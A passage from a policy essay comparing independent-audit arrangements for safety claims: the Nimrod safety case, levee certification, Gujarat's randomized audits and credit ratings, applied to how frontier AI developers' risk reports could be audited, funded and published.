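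Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. He lists a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Many of the cases were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as deadly ones, and were written to prove that equipment was safe rather than to find out how it might fail. Auditors usually checked whether the writers had followed the process, and seldom whether the argument was right.

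Having an outside challenger did not prevent these faults in the Nimrod safety case. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser, and it approved BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. With three organizations involved, each could assume that another had done the checking.

An examiner adds most when it looks for hazards before reading the builder's list. Suppose the builder misses 20 percent of serious hazards, and an examiner who searches independently also misses 20 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4 percent. If the examiner only reviews the hazards on the builder's list, even a careful review leaves the original 20 percent undiscovered.

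Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed services and their regulator to take the cases back from the manufacturers, give crews and maintenance staff a major role, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He also called for an independent regulator, which opened in April 2010, according to the MAA External Audit Panel.

The Nimrod evidence therefore supports giving the job to the people who run a system more than to the company that built it. An AI developer usually builds and runs its own systems, but the employees who write its risk report may not be the ones who run its safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 report might have been more accurate if the company had asked whoever managed contractors' access to the models to confirm that the filters were on.

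### Levels of AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check both the safety claims of leading AI developers and how these companies work. The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Time | Rough cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
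| AAL-1 | Mostly the company's statements, with some tests | Weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Mostly evidence the auditor gathers | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Full access to the company's activities | Years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-resistant records and several audit teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Unknown ways to defeat the checks |

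Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet practical. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

An AAL-1 audit would probably have missed Anthropic's disabled filters, because the auditor would have accepted the company's description of whose traffic the filters covered. An AAL-2 auditor might have found the problem, but only by sampling contractors' traffic. The levels would help readers only if companies stated them prominently. If a company said only that it had been "audited", people could mistake three weeks of limited testing for a finding that the company was safe, much as they misread levee accreditation.

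Some of the 48 contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain work or influence if auditing spread. Their expertise is useful, but their jobs give them a reason to favor more audits. The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are very uncertain.

### Who would choose and pay AI auditors

Under the audit proposal, lead auditors couldn't directly own shares in the company they examined, and their pay couldn't depend on the result. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to seek out a friendly auditor. A separate body, modeled on the one Congress created after Enron, would inspect auditors and could withdraw their credentials. It might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, the closest equivalent to the rechecks in Gujarat.

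Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a payment model, because there is little evidence about which works best. They suggest that insurers, regulators, customers or an industry levy could pay, and they wanted to see progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced that autumn covered access and publication, but the companies still chose their own evaluators.

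Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, rotate them after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. A company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, enough for perhaps 10 to 50 AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each.

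Money alone wouldn't provide enough people to do that many audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist nonprofits and government institutes probably have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR already accepts no payment from the companies it assesses. Its main weakness is that companies can withdraw access, and a fund would do little about that. In Gujarat, a plant couldn't dismiss its auditor. Assessors paid by an AI fund would need the same protection, through a law or contract that lets them finish their assigned work.

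The fund's origins could also compromise it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, convene the founders and provide the first money. This might be the fastest way to start, but the developers shouldn't choose the fund's board or decide which assessors qualify, because they would then still have influence over the assessors through the fund.

### Should outside assessment remain a complement?

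The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives outsiders a more limited role, saying their assessments can "complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal safety work. Outsiders can confirm the developer's results, test its claims by other methods, or supply expertise it lacks. Developers decide when to involve them and how deeply.

The forum is right that outsiders can't replace internal safety work, since they can't watch every training run or repair a broken safeguard. But that doesn't mean the developer should decide when it needs checking. A developer will see little reason to invite a deep examination if it sincerely believes its safeguards work, and even less if it has something to hide.

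According to the forum's own account, repeating a developer's tests can catch errors in how the developer carried them out, but reviewing the testing methods can't. A company could truthfully announce either as an "outside assessment", so the announcement should state which one the outsider did.

Rules for publication matter as much as rules for access. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. If the company wrote the summary, the auditor would attest that it was fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. In METR's November assessment, an arbitrator could have judged whether Anthropic needed to remove so much of the evidence.

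If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors can. Silence would then count against the company, as it does against Grossman's apple seller. An arbitrator would make the rule fairer, since some refusals protect customers' data or security secrets.

### How the arrangements compare

In the table's selection, payment and editing columns, "strong" means the examined party has little control. In the other columns, it means the examiner sees most of what matters, faces a real recheck, or loses something substantial by being wrong. The ratings are judgments about typical cases.

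| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | What the examiner sees | Who edits | Who rechecks | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corps rating of a levee it built | Weak: Corps | Weak: Corps | Strong: site and records | Weak: Corps, with sponsor | Weak: other Corps offices | Weak: law largely shields government |
| Levee certification | Weak: sponsor | Weak: sponsor | Strong: site and records | Strong: engineer | Weak: FEMA checks completeness | Partial: engineer risks a lawsuit |
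| Outside review of Corps studies | Partial: contractor the Corps hires | Weak: Corps | Partial: project study | Strong: panel | Partial: GAO has audited the system | Weak: panel only advises |
| AI developer's risk report | Weak: developer | Weak: developer | Strong: internal records | Weak: developer | Partial: reviewers it invites | Partial: fines for some false statements |
| METR under Anthropic's October terms | Weak: Anthropic | Strong: donors | Strong: close to risk team's access | Partial: limited redactions | Weak: no routine recheck | Weak: mainly reputation |
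| UK AI Security Institute | Partial: developer must agree | Strong: taxpayers | Partial: what developer provides | Partial: government | Weak: no routine public recheck | Partial: ministers answer to Parliament |
| Liability insurer | Weak: client | Weak: client | Partial: disclosures and inspections | Weak: price usually private | Weak: few large claims | Strong: insurer pays, up to the limit |
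| Gujarat experiment | Strong: random draw | Strong: central pool | Partial: scheduled visits | Strong: auditor | Strong: second team repeats 20% | Partial: lower pay, possible ban |

Only the Gujarat experiment has a strong recheck. Adding one elsewhere would be easier than replacing the whole system. FEMA could send a second engineer to a random sample of certified levees while sponsors kept hiring the first. An AI developer could let a second evaluator repeat a few of METR's checks without telling the developer or METR in advance which ones. The Gujarat experiment doesn't prove that rechecks alone would work, but they would at least show how often the first examiner was wrong.

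The comparison also shows that the threat of a ruinous lawsuit may lead evaluators to refuse the most dangerous cases, as some engineering firms have declined levee work. Brundage and colleagues therefore support limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but caution against leaving neither the auditor nor the developer liable. An auditor who signs off without reading the evidence, as QinetiQ did, shouldn't qualify for that protection.

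### Do several statements inform or confuse?

Several estimates of the same risk can be more accurate than one, but only if the speakers don't all make the same mistake. Suppose n parties each make an unbiased estimate with a typical error of σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is:

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If three parties make estimates with unrelated errors, the typical error of their average is 42 percent smaller than that of a single estimate. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, it is only 7 percent smaller. FEMA's premiums and the Corps' ratings can share an error because FEMA uses the Corps' estimates for many levees. METR's October review of misalignment risk relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so METR could find flaws in the reasoning but not facts that the report left out.

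Shared incentives can also produce agreement. After 1974, S&P and Moody's both depended on issuers for their fees, so matching ratings were weaker evidence than an investor might have thought. S&P's ratings had been more informative when they differed from Moody's. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests added information for a similar reason, since the institute ran them itself and Anthropic raised its risk rating after learning the results.

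If several examiners estimate the residual risk and the builder always quotes the lowest estimate, the published figure will on average be too low, even when every estimate is unbiased. The same was true for the builder that chose the safest-looking of five designs.

A single page could show every estimate of the same quantity, with its date, its range of uncertainty and the evidence each party gathered for itself. The page should also name any examiner that started but didn't publish. Residents and customers could then tell whether a second estimate was independent or just repeated the first, and they could see if a builder had dropped an unfavorable one.
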